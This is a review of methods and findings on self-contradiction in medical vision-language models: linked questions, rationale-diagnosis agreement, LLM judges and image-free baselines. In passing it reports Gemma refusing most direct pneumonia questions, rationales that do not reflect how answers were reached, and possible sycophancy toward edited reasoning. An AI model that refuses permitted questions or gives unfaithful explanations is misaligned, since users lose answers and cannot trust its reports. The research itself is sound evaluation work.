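| Gemini-2.5-Flash | On | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Seed1.5-VL | Off | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Seed1.5-VL | On | 91.7% | 76.0% |

Thinking made Gemini-2.5-Flash noticeably less stable but barely changed its accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the reasoning adds randomness. The effect on Seed1.5-VL was small, and two models are too few to show what thinking usually does.

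The scores can be converted into the chance that two answers to the same question differ. When three yes-or-no answers are not all the same, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance is two-thirds of the share of questions with inconsistent answers. This gives 8.6 percent without thinking and 14.5 percent with thinking for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 5.0 and 5.5 percent for Seed1.5-VL. Rates this high could produce many contradictions by chance in a test that asks each question only once.

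### Cell counts in pathology

*See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring contradictions. Its benchmark, PathoVernier, has 759 questions about 553 small images of stained tissue, which four pathologists reviewed. A model has to report how many nuclei of each type it sees and then answer a question based on the counts. For example, it may have to say whether the top half of an image has "much more" tumor nuclei than the bottom half (about twice as many or more), "much fewer" (half as many or fewer) or a "comparable" number. Simple arithmetic can therefore show whether the model's answer is consistent with its counts.

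The paper's consistency score is the share of replies in which the model's answer agrees with its own counts. The score does not use reference labels, so 1 minus the score is a contradiction rate. It excludes replies that cannot be tested, such as those where two regions tie for the highest count. For questions that ask for both a region and the proportion of a cell type in it, the score covers only the region.

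Zhang and colleagues report this score only for versions of ASPECT, a model they trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. Its consistency was 0.94 after supervised training on example answers. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable replies, and compared several rewards.

| Reward | Answer accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
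| Correct answers | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Agreement with its own counts | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The final model contradicted its own counts in about 1 percent of testable replies. This test is much easier than one that uses separate sessions, because the counts are already in the reply. The training also rewarded this kind of agreement directly.

Even when the final model answered correctly and gave all the required counts, 49 percent of those counts were off by more than one nucleus and more than 10 percent. In one image, it reported 47 tumor nuclei in total, close to the reference count of 46, but placed 36 of them in a region that contained 10. It then chose that region as the densest, which was wrong but agreed with its counts.

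The paper scores GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro only against reference labels, so these scores do not show how often either model contradicted itself. GPT-5.5 answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, and its counts implied the reference conclusion in 65 percent of testable replies. The figures for Gemini-3.1-Pro were 63 and 71 percent.

One of the paper's examples shows how rounding can cause a contradiction. Qwen3-VL-8B estimated 6.5 tumor nuclei in one half of an image and 3.5 in the other, a ratio of about 1.9, and answered "comparable". It then reported the counts as 6 and 3, a ratio of exactly 2, which qualifies as "much more". The answer contradicts the reported counts but fits the original estimates. The reference counts were 15 and 2, so misreading the image was the more serious error.

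### Whether medical training helps

EndoCA provides the most direct evidence because it tests two models before and after adaptation to endoscopy. MedGemma-4B's inconsistency fell from 51.8 to 25.1 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 29.8 to 42.4 percent. Qwen's accuracy improved by 18 points on the main questions but by less than 4 on the linked ones. It may have learned to answer the longer questions without learning to read the images much better.

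MedGemma's improvement is also less clear than it looks, because adaptation more than doubled its number of correct main answers, which is the denominator of the score. Cases with a correct main answer and a wrong linked answer went from 18.3 to 18.7 percent of all main questions for MedGemma, and from 16.1 to 30.6 percent for Qwen. By this measure, adaptation did not reduce these conflicts in either model, although both models more often answered the main question and all its linked questions correctly.

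Models with broader medical training had no clear advantage on EndoCA. Lingshu-7B did about as well as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while LLaVA-Med and the original MedGemma-4B were the two most inconsistent models. LLaVA-Med is one of the oldest models in the test, so its result may reflect its age more than its medical training.

In the pathology study, the four existing medical and pathology models were all less accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B reported usable counts in only 12 of 759 replies, and the other three did so in one reply combined, so the consistency of all four is unknown. ASPECT shows that specialized training can produce very consistent replies when the training rewards consistency, but the size of the improvement is unknown without a consistency score for Qwen3-VL-8B.

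A model can be consistent by always answering "no", so a lower contradiction rate would not necessarily mean that the training had worked. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five models on chest radiographs, including 432 that showed a pneumothorax and 432 that did not. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to the pneumothorax question every time. MedGemma-4B detected 38 percent of the cases, and Lingshu-7B detected 67 percent.

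### Tests that start from the model's own diagnosis

Several recent benchmarks have some of the parts needed for a direct test of diagnostic contradictions, but they compare other things.

*CheXpercept* (2026) asks a chain of questions about one chest radiograph, starting with whether a lesion is present. When a model answers incorrectly, the tester replaces its answer in the conversation with the correct one before asking the next question. This helps show at which step the model's perception fails, but the later answers then follow the reference label instead of the model's own diagnosis.

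*HalluCXR* asked six models for a report, a yes-or-no answer and a list of possible diagnoses for each of 856 radiographs. It scored each reply separately without comparing the three, so it does not show how often a model's list of diagnoses conflicts with its report. An AI judge also looked for conflicting statements within single replies from five of the models. It found 149 contradictions in about 12,800 replies, roughly one for every 86, so contradictions within a single reply seem to be uncommon.

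*DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same 900 images for tasks in which a model describes a skin lesion and tasks in which it reasons toward a diagnosis. A tester could therefore check whether the description fits the diagnosis. The benchmark's standard scores for these tasks instead compare each reply with a reference that dermatologists revised.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) shows a model its own answer in a new session and asks whether it is correct. A model that rejects its own answer has contradicted itself, and these rejections could be counted without reference labels. The study uses labels because it tests whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It also asks about the answer as a whole, so a rejection does not show which finding the model disagrees with.

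In their mammography study, Nam and colleagues compare the category a model chooses with the rationale and confidence scores it gives in the same reply, not with its answers to separate questions.

None of the studies described here shows how often a current vision-language model, whether general-purpose or medical, contradicts its own diagnosis of a disease. The 2022 macular edema study comes closest, but it tested a small network unlike current models.

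Tests on other kinds of linked questions also leave out the newest commercial models. EndoCA covers GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, and PathoVernier covers GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tests whether they still report a lesion that has been erased from the image, not whether their answers to linked questions agree.

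## Checking whether the written explanation supports the diagnosis

Many vision-language models can explain their diagnoses, so a tester can check the explanation for contradictions without asking linked questions. The hard part is converting free text into a category that a program can compare with the diagnosis.

### From rationale to category

The tester asks the model for a diagnosis and a rationale in the same reply. A person or a program then reads the rationale alone and decides which diagnosis it supports. If that diagnosis differs from the stated one, the model has contradicted itself. The comparison does not need a reference label.

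Asking for an explanation can change the diagnosis. In *M3CoTBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions about 1,079 medical images, once requesting only the answer and once requesting step-by-step reasoning as well. Reasoning lowered accuracy for 15 of the models, although five of the drops were under one percentage point. Lingshu-7B's accuracy fell the most, from 50.0 to 42.1 percent. Testers should therefore also record the diagnosis each model gives without an explanation.

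The reader of the rationale should not see the model's answer, because knowing it makes support easier to find. Rationales often name the diagnosis, as in "This is BI-RADS 0 because the breast looks normal." Copying that category shows only that the model repeated itself. It is better to record the category the rationale names, delete the name, and then record the category the findings imply. The reader also needs a "no category" option, since a vague rationale neither supports nor contradicts a diagnosis.

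### Rules, language models and clinicians as readers

In their mammography study, Nam and colleagues used a rule-based matcher that looks for a category next to a cue such as "BI-RADS" or "density" and takes the last one if there are several. It also uses the official definitions to convert standard descriptions into categories, so "no abnormality" becomes BI-RADS 1. A matcher always gives the same result for the same text and is practical to run on the study's roughly 950,000 replies, but it can miss wordings that its developers did not anticipate.

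To validate the matcher, an annotator read 120 rationales, 15 for each combination of model and task, without seeing the matcher's output or the reference label. The annotator and the matcher agreed on 80.8 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.78. With only 120 rationales, the 95 percent interval for overall agreement is about 73 to 87 percent. Agreement was 83.3 percent for BI-RADS and 78.3 percent for breast density. The matcher misclassified about one rationale in five, enough to create many false contradictions or hide real ones.

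A language model, usually called a judge in this role, can read the rationales instead. On the same 120 rationales, the judge gpt-oss-20b agreed with the annotator 82.5 percent of the time (kappa 0.80), about as often as the matcher did. But when Nam and colleagues compared the judge with the matcher on about 8,000 rationales, the two methods agreed on only 70.6 percent. Agreement was 93.5 percent for MedGemma-4B's BI-RADS rationales and 58 percent for Lingshu-7B's. Most disagreements involved rationales that described a finding without naming a category, so the reader had to interpret the text. The disagreements went in both directions, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the matcher's, although Nam and colleagues call the matcher's rates a conservative lower bound.

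Judges are much more reliable when they only have to mark a short answer right or wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and a text-matching program agreed on 97.9 percent of 128,613 answers to closed questions about medical images. The judge also agreed with a non-expert annotator on 96.5 percent of 200 free-form answers. These figures don't show that the same judge can assess rationales. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports that a judge and one medical student agreed on the quality of 84.8 percent of 355 individual reasoning steps.

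An LLM judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the human reference is chosen. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), LLM judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in 51 percent.

A judge can also agree with experts overall and still miss many errors. For *BrainTRACE* (2026), two neuroradiologists and a judge independently looked for critical errors in 60 reasoning steps that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-30B had written about brain tumor scans. One neuroradiologist flagged 31 steps and the other 28. The published statistics are consistent with the judge flagging only 15, all of which both neuroradiologists also flagged. The judge therefore raised no false alarms but missed about half of the errors. A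 study that relied on it would have reported an error rate of 25 percent instead of roughly 50 percent.

Using several judges instead of one does not necessarily improve agreement with clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), requiring four judges to be unanimous gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter of two clinicians, compared with 0.55 for the best single judge.

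A persuasive rationale can also influence how a judge interprets the image. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether five medical vision-language models could identify false statements about images. Three of them caught 88–96 percent of the false statements without a rationale, but 70–74 percent when given one written by a clinician. A judge can check whether a rationale fits a diagnosis without seeing the image.

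It also helps to keep the scores for different judgments separate. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma-4B make five yes-or-no judgments about each reply, including whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether it contained a contradiction, and used the average as a training reward. A reply that failed both of these checks but passed the other three would still score 0.6, so an average of this kind is a poor measure of contradictions.

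Clinicians are best placed to decide what a set of findings implies, but they also disagree with each other. The *BrainTRACE* neuroradiologists had a kappa of 0.77 for critical errors, after one of them rescored the steps under the final instructions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47. A study should therefore have at least two clinicians read the same rationales independently, and report how well they agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with each of them. The sample should include many apparent contradictions, since a random sample may contain too few to show how often the judge is wrong about them.

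### Four models reading mammograms

In a study published in November 2026, Nam and colleagues tested two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, and two general-purpose models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. All four are small models with downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

The images came from two mammogram collections, RSNA and EMBED. RSNA had 5,106 questions about BI-RADS categories and 5,821 about breast density, each with one image. EMBED had 14,303 BI-RADS questions, each with 1 to 15 views from one examination. The BI-RADS categories are 0 (incomplete), 1 (negative), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious), 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) and 6 (cancer already confirmed by biopsy). Breast density runs from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense).

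A single prompt asked for the best answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each option, and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers added "None of the above" to the options so that a model could reject an unsuitable image.

Accuracy on BI-RADS was poor. The best model, MedGemma-4B, answered 42.4 percent of the RSNA questions and 36.7 percent of the EMBED questions correctly, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 59.4 and 62.1 percent. On density, Lingshu-7B scored 49.3 percent, above the 42.6 percent from always choosing the most common category.

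The table shows how often the answer, the rationale's category, both or neither matched the reference BI-RADS label on the RSNA images. The paper gives the last column directly, and the others are calculated from its accuracy figures, so they may be off by about a percentage point. The table excludes replies with no readable category, which were a third of Qwen2-VL-7B's replies and less than 4 percent of each other model's.

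| Model | Both right | Only answer right | Only rationale right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 34% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Lingshu-7B | 12% | under 1% | 5% | 83% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8% | under 1% | 4% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 92% |

On density, both were right in 32 to 48 percent of replies and both were wrong in 52 to 67 percent.

The last column does not show how often the answer and the rationale agreed, because both can be wrong and still contradict each other. Nam and colleagues define a direct measure of disagreement, the share of replies in which the answer differs from the rationale's category, but do not report its value.

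The published figures do set limits on it. If only one of the two is right, they must differ. Let a be the accuracy of the answers, r the accuracy of the rationales and d the share of replies in which both are wrong. Then:

share with exactly one right = 2(1 − d) − a − r

For MedGemma-4B on the RSNA images, the minimum disagreement is 2(1 − 0.56) − 0.424 − 0.358, or about 10 percent. The maximum is 66 percent, which would require the diagnosis and rationale to give different categories whenever both are wrong. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the range is 5 to 97 percent. These ranges are too wide to determine whether the models' diagnoses usually match their rationales.

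According to the matcher, at least 62 percent of Lingshu-7B's replies on the EMBED images gave a rationale that contradicted the answer. The rationale was right and the answer wrong in 54.6 percent of replies, and the published accuracies imply that only the answer was right in another 7 percent. Nam and colleagues explain that the model kept choosing the same wrong category regardless of its rationale. The rationales were right 57.6 percent of the time, but describing every breast as normal would have been right 62.1 percent of the time, so they are not evidence that the model read the images well. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge and the matcher often disagreed about Lingshu-7B's BI-RADS rationales on the RSNA images.

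The matcher can also miss a contradiction. In the InternVL3-8B example described earlier, the model answered BI-RADS 0, but its rationale described a normal breast (category 1). The matcher counted this as agreement, presumably because the rationale named category 0. Nam and colleagues write that the findings in replies like this often failed to justify the category, but they do not give a rate.

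A model should also give its highest confidence score to the answer it chooses. On the EMBED images, Lingshu-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B gave almost no confidence to the categories they selected. In another test, the researchers replaced the RSNA mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or removed it. MedGemma-4B never chose "None of the above" for BI-RADS in this test and reported about 95 percent confidence in the category it picked. InternVL3-8B chose "None of the above" 91 percent of the time, up from 14 percent with the real images.

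Rewording the question changed 5 to 22 percent of the BI-RADS answers on the RSNA images. Shuffling the options and adding extra ones, such as "Not Assessable", changed 57 percent of InternVL3-8B's answers, 77 percent of MedGemma-4B's and 99 percent of Qwen2-VL-7B's. The extra options account for much of Qwen2-VL-7B's result, because it switched to one of them or to "None of the above" on 56 percent of all questions. It would be useful to check whether the rationale changes when the answer does. If the model describes the same findings before and after, at least one of the two answers probably does not follow from them.

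### Comparing skin findings with the reasoning

Requiring a model to list its findings in a fixed format avoids much of the difficulty of reading free text. Ru and colleagues did this in one reasoning task in their skin disease benchmark, published with a model called DermoGPT. In that task, a model writes its reasoning, fills in a checklist of visible features, and then gives a final diagnosis. For images taken with a skin microscope, the checklist has seven items, such as whether the pigment network is absent, typical or atypical.

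An automated check on the benchmark's 900 main images looks for conflicts between the checklist and the reasoning. For example, it counts a contradiction if the model records "no pigment network" but cites a pigment network as evidence. Ru and colleagues say this checks whether the skin features are consistent with the diagnosis, but the example compares two descriptions of the features. A model could pass by describing the same features twice, even if they do not support its diagnosis. Testing whether they do would require rules for which features exclude each diagnosis, and few skin diseases are defined strictly enough for this.

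The benchmark's main results are scores from a judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which compares the reply with the dermatologists' reference without access to the image. The judge also penalizes reasoning that contradicts the checklist. On this task, the best version of DermoGPT scored 66.6 out of 100, the model it was built from scored 53.4, and dermatologists scored 78.4. The score combines correctness and consistency, and the main results do not count contradictions separately, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from fewer contradictions.

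Ru and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, by having GPT-5 also score two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, on four tasks. The two judges' average scores correlated at 0.88, partly because some tasks are harder than others. On the lesion description task, Gemini-2.5-Pro put GPT-4o-mini 1.4 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B, while GPT-5 put it 6.4 points behind. Clinicians also reviewed 20 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's decisions and rated their reasonableness above 4 out of 5 on average. They saw the judge's reasoning first, so this is weaker evidence than if they had scored the models' replies independently.

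### Diagnosing from the model's own description

Another approach is to have a second model make a diagnosis from the first model's description of the image. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues tried this in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (April 2026) with LLaVA, Gemma and their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model described 400 images in detail, 100 for each of four conditions (brain tumor, pneumonia, skin cancer and invasive breast cancer). Half of the images for each condition showed the disease. GPT-5.1 then judged from each description alone whether the disease was present.

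The researchers tested whether direct questions fail to reveal what a model has detected. They measured F1, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are right with the share of diseased cases detected. For pneumonia, Gemma's average F1 rose from about 54 percent with direct questions to 65 percent with descriptions, and MedGemma's rose from 59 to 64 percent. Gemma improved by 23 points on skin cancer, to 65 percent. MedGemma's score for brain tumors barely changed, from 83 to 84 percent, and all the models stayed near chance on breast cancer.

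These gains do not necessarily mean that the descriptions contained hidden knowledge. When asked directly whether pneumonia was present, Gemma refused to answer in 84 percent of cases, and its direct score counted those refusals as wrong. GPT-5.1 never refused. Answering "yes" for every image would give an F1 of 67 percent on these balanced sets, so an F1 of 65 percent is not impressive on its own.

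McLaughlin and colleagues compared both sets of diagnoses with reference labels, not with each other. A model could therefore have the same F1 score by both methods while giving opposite diagnoses for many images. To measure contradictions, a tester would compare GPT-5.1's diagnosis with the first model's answer for each image.

That version of the test would need a "cannot tell" option, because GPT-5.1 had to answer "yes" or "no" even if a description left out the relevant part of the image. Of the two description prompts, the neutral one is a better choice, because the other named the disease, which could influence what the model reported. As with linked questions, the tester would also need to repeat both the description and the direct answer. GPT-5.1 may also apply different medical knowledge from the first model, so a conflict could mean that either the first model or GPT-5.1 misinterpreted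 the first model's findings.

### Consistency as a regular order of steps

*M3CoTBench* includes a score called "consistency" that measures something else. Jiang and colleagues label each step of a model's reasoning by type, such as identifying the kind of scan, describing a feature, making a diagnosis or adding further analysis. They then measure how similar the order of these steps is across questions of the same kind. For two sequences P and Q, the similarity is:

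length of the longest sequence of steps found in the same order in both / length of the longer of P and Q

For example, "scan, feature, diagnosis" and "scan, diagnosis" share two steps in the same order. The longer sequence has three steps, so their similarity is two-thirds. The score for each of 13 tasks is the average similarity to the most typical sequence, and the final score is the average over the tasks.

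Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 85.2 percent. GPT-5 had the lowest, 65.4 percent, because it often left out intermediate steps. These scores don't measure whether the reasoning supported the answer. A model that always named the scan, described a feature and gave a diagnosis, in that order, would score 100 percent even if every diagnosis contradicted the feature before it.

### Whether the rationale shows how the model reached its answer

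An explanation can fit a diagnosis without showing how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the diagnosis. The comparisons above test only whether the explanation fits the diagnosis, not whether it is faithful.

In the mammography study, the prompt put the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The explanation may still describe a feature that affected the answer, but the text alone cannot show this. Reasoning that comes before the answer can affect it, but may not.

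A tester can check for such an effect by editing the reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a way to do this for medical images. A vision-language model first writes its reasoning and an answer. A second prompt then asks for a change to one medically important detail, such as left to right or present to absent, that would lead someone relying only on the edited text to a different answer. The rest of the text stays the same. The tester gives the edited reasoning back to the model and checks whether its answer changes.

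If the answer stays the same after a detail in the rationale is edited, the model probably did not depend on that detail, even if the original rationale presented it as decisive. If the answer changes to fit the edit, the reasoning may have influenced it, or the model may have treated the edited text as a statement from the user and gone along with it, a tendency called sycophancy. A useful control is to present the same altered detail as someone else's opinion and compare how often the answer changes.

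Clinicians who read only a model's finished rationale cannot tell whether it reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which concerns patient measurements over time rather than images, four experienced specialists compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases. Their agreement on which explanation was more faithful was no better than chance (kappa = −0.06). The paper attributes this to small differences between the explanations and to the specialists' different thresholds for calling a tie. A clinician can judge whether exudates in the macula justify a particular grade, but finding out whether they led the model to that grade requires changing the image or the reasoning and querying the model again.

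## What consistency says about accuracy, hallucination and use of the image

If a consistency rule has no exceptions, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, but agreement doesn't prove that the answers are true. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to programs that sort phrases into categories in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. If the programs label a phrase as both a city and an animal, at least one label is wrong. Their method also treats agreement as evidence that the programs are right. This is reasonable only if the programs are usually right and tend to make different mistakes.

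### How many errors show up as contradictions

Suppose a tester asks two equivalent yes-or-no questions about every image. Let e₁ be the share of images on which the first answer is wrong, e₂ the share on which the second is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. The answers contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the first is wrong on e₁ − b of the images, and only the second on e₂ − b, so:

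contradiction rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

The earlier *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) gives the same relation in terms of agreement, which is one minus the contradiction rate.

In the example with 100 retinal photographs, the model got 25 diagnoses and 30 exudate answers wrong, and both were wrong on 15 images. The formula gives 25 + 30 − (2 × 15), or 25 contradictions. Each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer, so the contradictions account for 25 of the model's 55 wrong answers. The other 30 are in the 15 pairs where both answers are wrong but agree with each other.

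Without reference labels, a tester can measure the contradiction rate c but not e₁, e₂ or b. The average error rate on the two questions can then be anywhere from c/2, if every agreeing pair is right, to 1 − c/2, if every agreeing pair is wrong. For the 100 photographs, that range is 12.5 to 87.5 percent, and the true average is 27.5 percent. The two error rates can differ by at most c, so a model with a low contradiction rate is about equally accurate on both questions, but that accuracy could be high or low.

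Assuming that errors are independent gives a precise estimate of the error rate, but the estimate is often wrong. If both questions had the same error rate e and independent errors, the contradiction rate would be 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 25 percent gives an error rate of 14.6 percent, about half the true average. The estimate is too low because the model in the example tends to get both answers wrong on the same images.

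Three equivalent questions seem to offer a way out. If a₁₂ is the share of images on which the first two answers agree, then for independent errors:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Each pair of questions gives one such equation. Platanios and colleagues showed in 2014 that the three equations determine all three error rates if every answer is right more than half the time. But if each answer is wrong on 20 percent of images, and all three are wrong together on 15 percent, every pair agrees 90 percent of the time and the equations give an error rate of only 5.3 percent.

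The 2014 paper also has a version for errors that are not independent. This version has more unknowns than equations, so it chooses the solution with the least dependent errors. Its estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates on two datasets. In one, the classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling and the words around it. A vision-language model's answers to linked questions don't have this advantage, since they all rely on evidence from the same image encoder.

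### One misreading can produce several matching errors

Suppose a model mistakes a reflection near the center of a retinal photograph for an exudate. It may then give grade 2 and report exudates both in the image and in the macula. All three answers are false, but they don't contradict each other because they follow from the same mistake. Asking more questions about exudates in the macula would probably produce more false answers that agree with these.

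Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, found a clear case of this with a much simpler task. They showed four commercial models eye charts made up of the letter E facing right, left, up or down. On four of the charts, all 61 letters faced the same way. They called a model self-consistent on one of these charts if it reported the same direction for every letter, even if that direction was wrong. The table shows the results for the models' faster mode.

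| Model | Self-consistent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% |

Gemini read at least 88 percent of the letters correctly on the chart where they all faced right, but only 11 percent when they faced left, 1.4 percent when they faced down and none when they faced up. "Right" accounted for 59 percent of its wrong answers. Claude also misread every letter on the upward chart, mostly as facing down.

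The accuracy figures also include two charts with mixed directions, on which Gemini did better. On the four uniform charts alone, assuming a similar number of trials for each, it was correct only about a quarter of the time, which is no better than always answering "right".

This was an easier test of consistency than separate linked questions, because the model reported all the letters in one reply. The researchers used consumer chat apps and did not always record the exact version, so the results are not a reliable ranking of current models. They do show that a model can get a nearly perfect consistency score when most of its answers are wrong.

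Comparing different models worked much better in this study. Wasif and colleagues used the most common answer across all models, modes and testers in place of the correct one. The share of answers that matched it was almost the same as accuracy for all eight combinations of model and mode, with a correlation of 0.998. For example, Gemini's faster mode matched the most common answer 44.2 percent of the time and was right 43.0 percent of the time. Each combination's own answers counted toward the most common answer, which inflates the correlation slightly. The method also fails if most models share a misreading.

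### Testing the model without the image

A model can also give consistent answers without using the image, as with the model that answers "healthy" and "no exudates" for every photograph. The simplest check is a text-only baseline, in which the tester asks the same question without the image and compares the two answers.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, using six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest radiograph benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

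These figures include answers that are right by chance. A model that scores 80 percent on balanced yes-or-no questions with images, and guesses at random without them, still keeps 62.5 percent of its accuracy. But chance cannot explain how a text-only model outperformed radiologists. The model must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

A model's performance without the image also depends on how the tester removes it. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Without that warning, the models in the study often described an image that did not exist. A text-only baseline should therefore use the same prompt as the main test, with only the image removed.

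### Stable answers that do not depend on the image

In *Consistent but Dangerous* (March 2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted questions into four groups by whether the answer stayed the same when they reworded the question and whether it changed when they removed the image (the text-only baseline). They call an answer "ideal" if it is stable and image-reliant, "fragile" if it is unstable but image-reliant, "dangerous" if it is stable but not image-reliant, and "worst" if it is neither stable nor image-reliant.

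The study tested five versions of two models on yes-or-no questions about American and Spanish chest radiographs. Three were MedGemma-4B models: the original, one with five adapted layers and one with all 34 layers adapted. The other two were the original LLaVA-Rad and an adapted version. The adaptations trained the models to answer reworded questions the same way. The flip rate here is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changed the answer.

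| Model | Radiographs | Flip rate | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | American | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma | Spanish | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers adapted | American | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers adapted | Spanish | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| MedGemma, all layers adapted | American | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
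| MedGemma, all layers adapted | Spanish | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | American | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | Spanish | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | American | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | Spanish | 25.4% | 29.9% | 5.2% | 44.7% | 20.2% |

The most extreme results came from the original LLaVA-Rad on the Spanish images, where 99.3 percent of all its answers, stable and unstable, stayed the same when the image was removed.

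Across the ten rows, the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers had a correlation of −0.89. Sadanandan and Behzadan urge caution because there are only ten data points, from just two model families. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions. Only stable answers can be "dangerous", so a model with a high flip rate has fewer answers that could qualify.

Comparing the flip rate with all the unchanged answers, stable or not, avoids this problem and gives a correlation of −0.83. The correlation still depends heavily on two of the Spanish results, those for the original MedGemma and the original LLaVA-Rad, and weakens to about −0.49 without them. The study is good evidence that a model can be stable without using the image, but weak evidence that more stable models usually use it less.

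The problem did not show up in accuracy or confidence either. LLaVA-Rad answered 82.6 percent of the Spanish questions correctly, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 81 percent. Across the models, "dangerous" answers on the Spanish images tended to be more confident than "fragile" ones. A system that discarded uncertain answers would therefore remove many that depended on the image and keep many that did not.

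### Why an unchanged answer may still use the image

A model can use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed from the text alone. How often this happens depends on how accurate its guesses are. If a model's text-only answers are right 80 percent of the time, it would keep 80 percent of them even if it read every image perfectly.

The accuracies that Sadanandan and Behzadan report for each group imply that the original MedGemma would have answered about 98 percent of the Spanish questions correctly without the image, compared with 42 percent with it. If it had read every image perfectly, about 98 percent of its answers would still have been the same without the image, so the test would have classified nearly all the stable ones as "dangerous".

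The same calculation strengthens the case that LLaVA-Rad does not use the images well. Its text-only answers were right for about 600 of 732 questions and wrong for 132. A model that used the images well would have corrected most of those 132 answers, but LLaVA-Rad corrected only 5. Testers can report the number of corrected answers alongside the share of unchanged answers, although counting corrections requires reference labels.

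Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, used a similar approach with yes-or-no questions about pathology images. They trained a model on the questions alone, and it answered 85.5 percent of the test questions correctly. Six models that were trained with existing methods and received the images scored 84 to 89 percent on the full test, but only 54 to 63 percent on the 488 questions the text-only model got wrong.

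The image can also affect a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In one of the "dangerous" examples, an adapted MedGemma answered "no" to a question about an acute abnormality both times, but its probability of "yes" was 7 percent with the image and 18 percent without it. LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on the Spanish images also shifted noticeably in nearly every case, though too little to change its answers.

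Lan and colleagues measure this influence with a margin, the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. They calculate how much the margin falls when they cover the relevant part of the image, then subtract how much it falls when they cover a random area of the same size. A large difference means that the model depends on the relevant area and isn't just reacting to part of the image being covered.

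They applied this to questions about hard exudates from the macular edema dataset of the 2022 study. Two small models with the same design answered 80.5 and 80.4 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers had trained the second to depend on the region each question was about. Covering that region lowered the first model's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and the second's by 16.9, while covering a random area changed each model's accuracy by less than a point. The models were therefore almost equally accurate on the original images but depended on the evidence to very different degrees. Calculating the margin requires access to a model's probabilities, but a tester can measure the drop in accuracy with any model.

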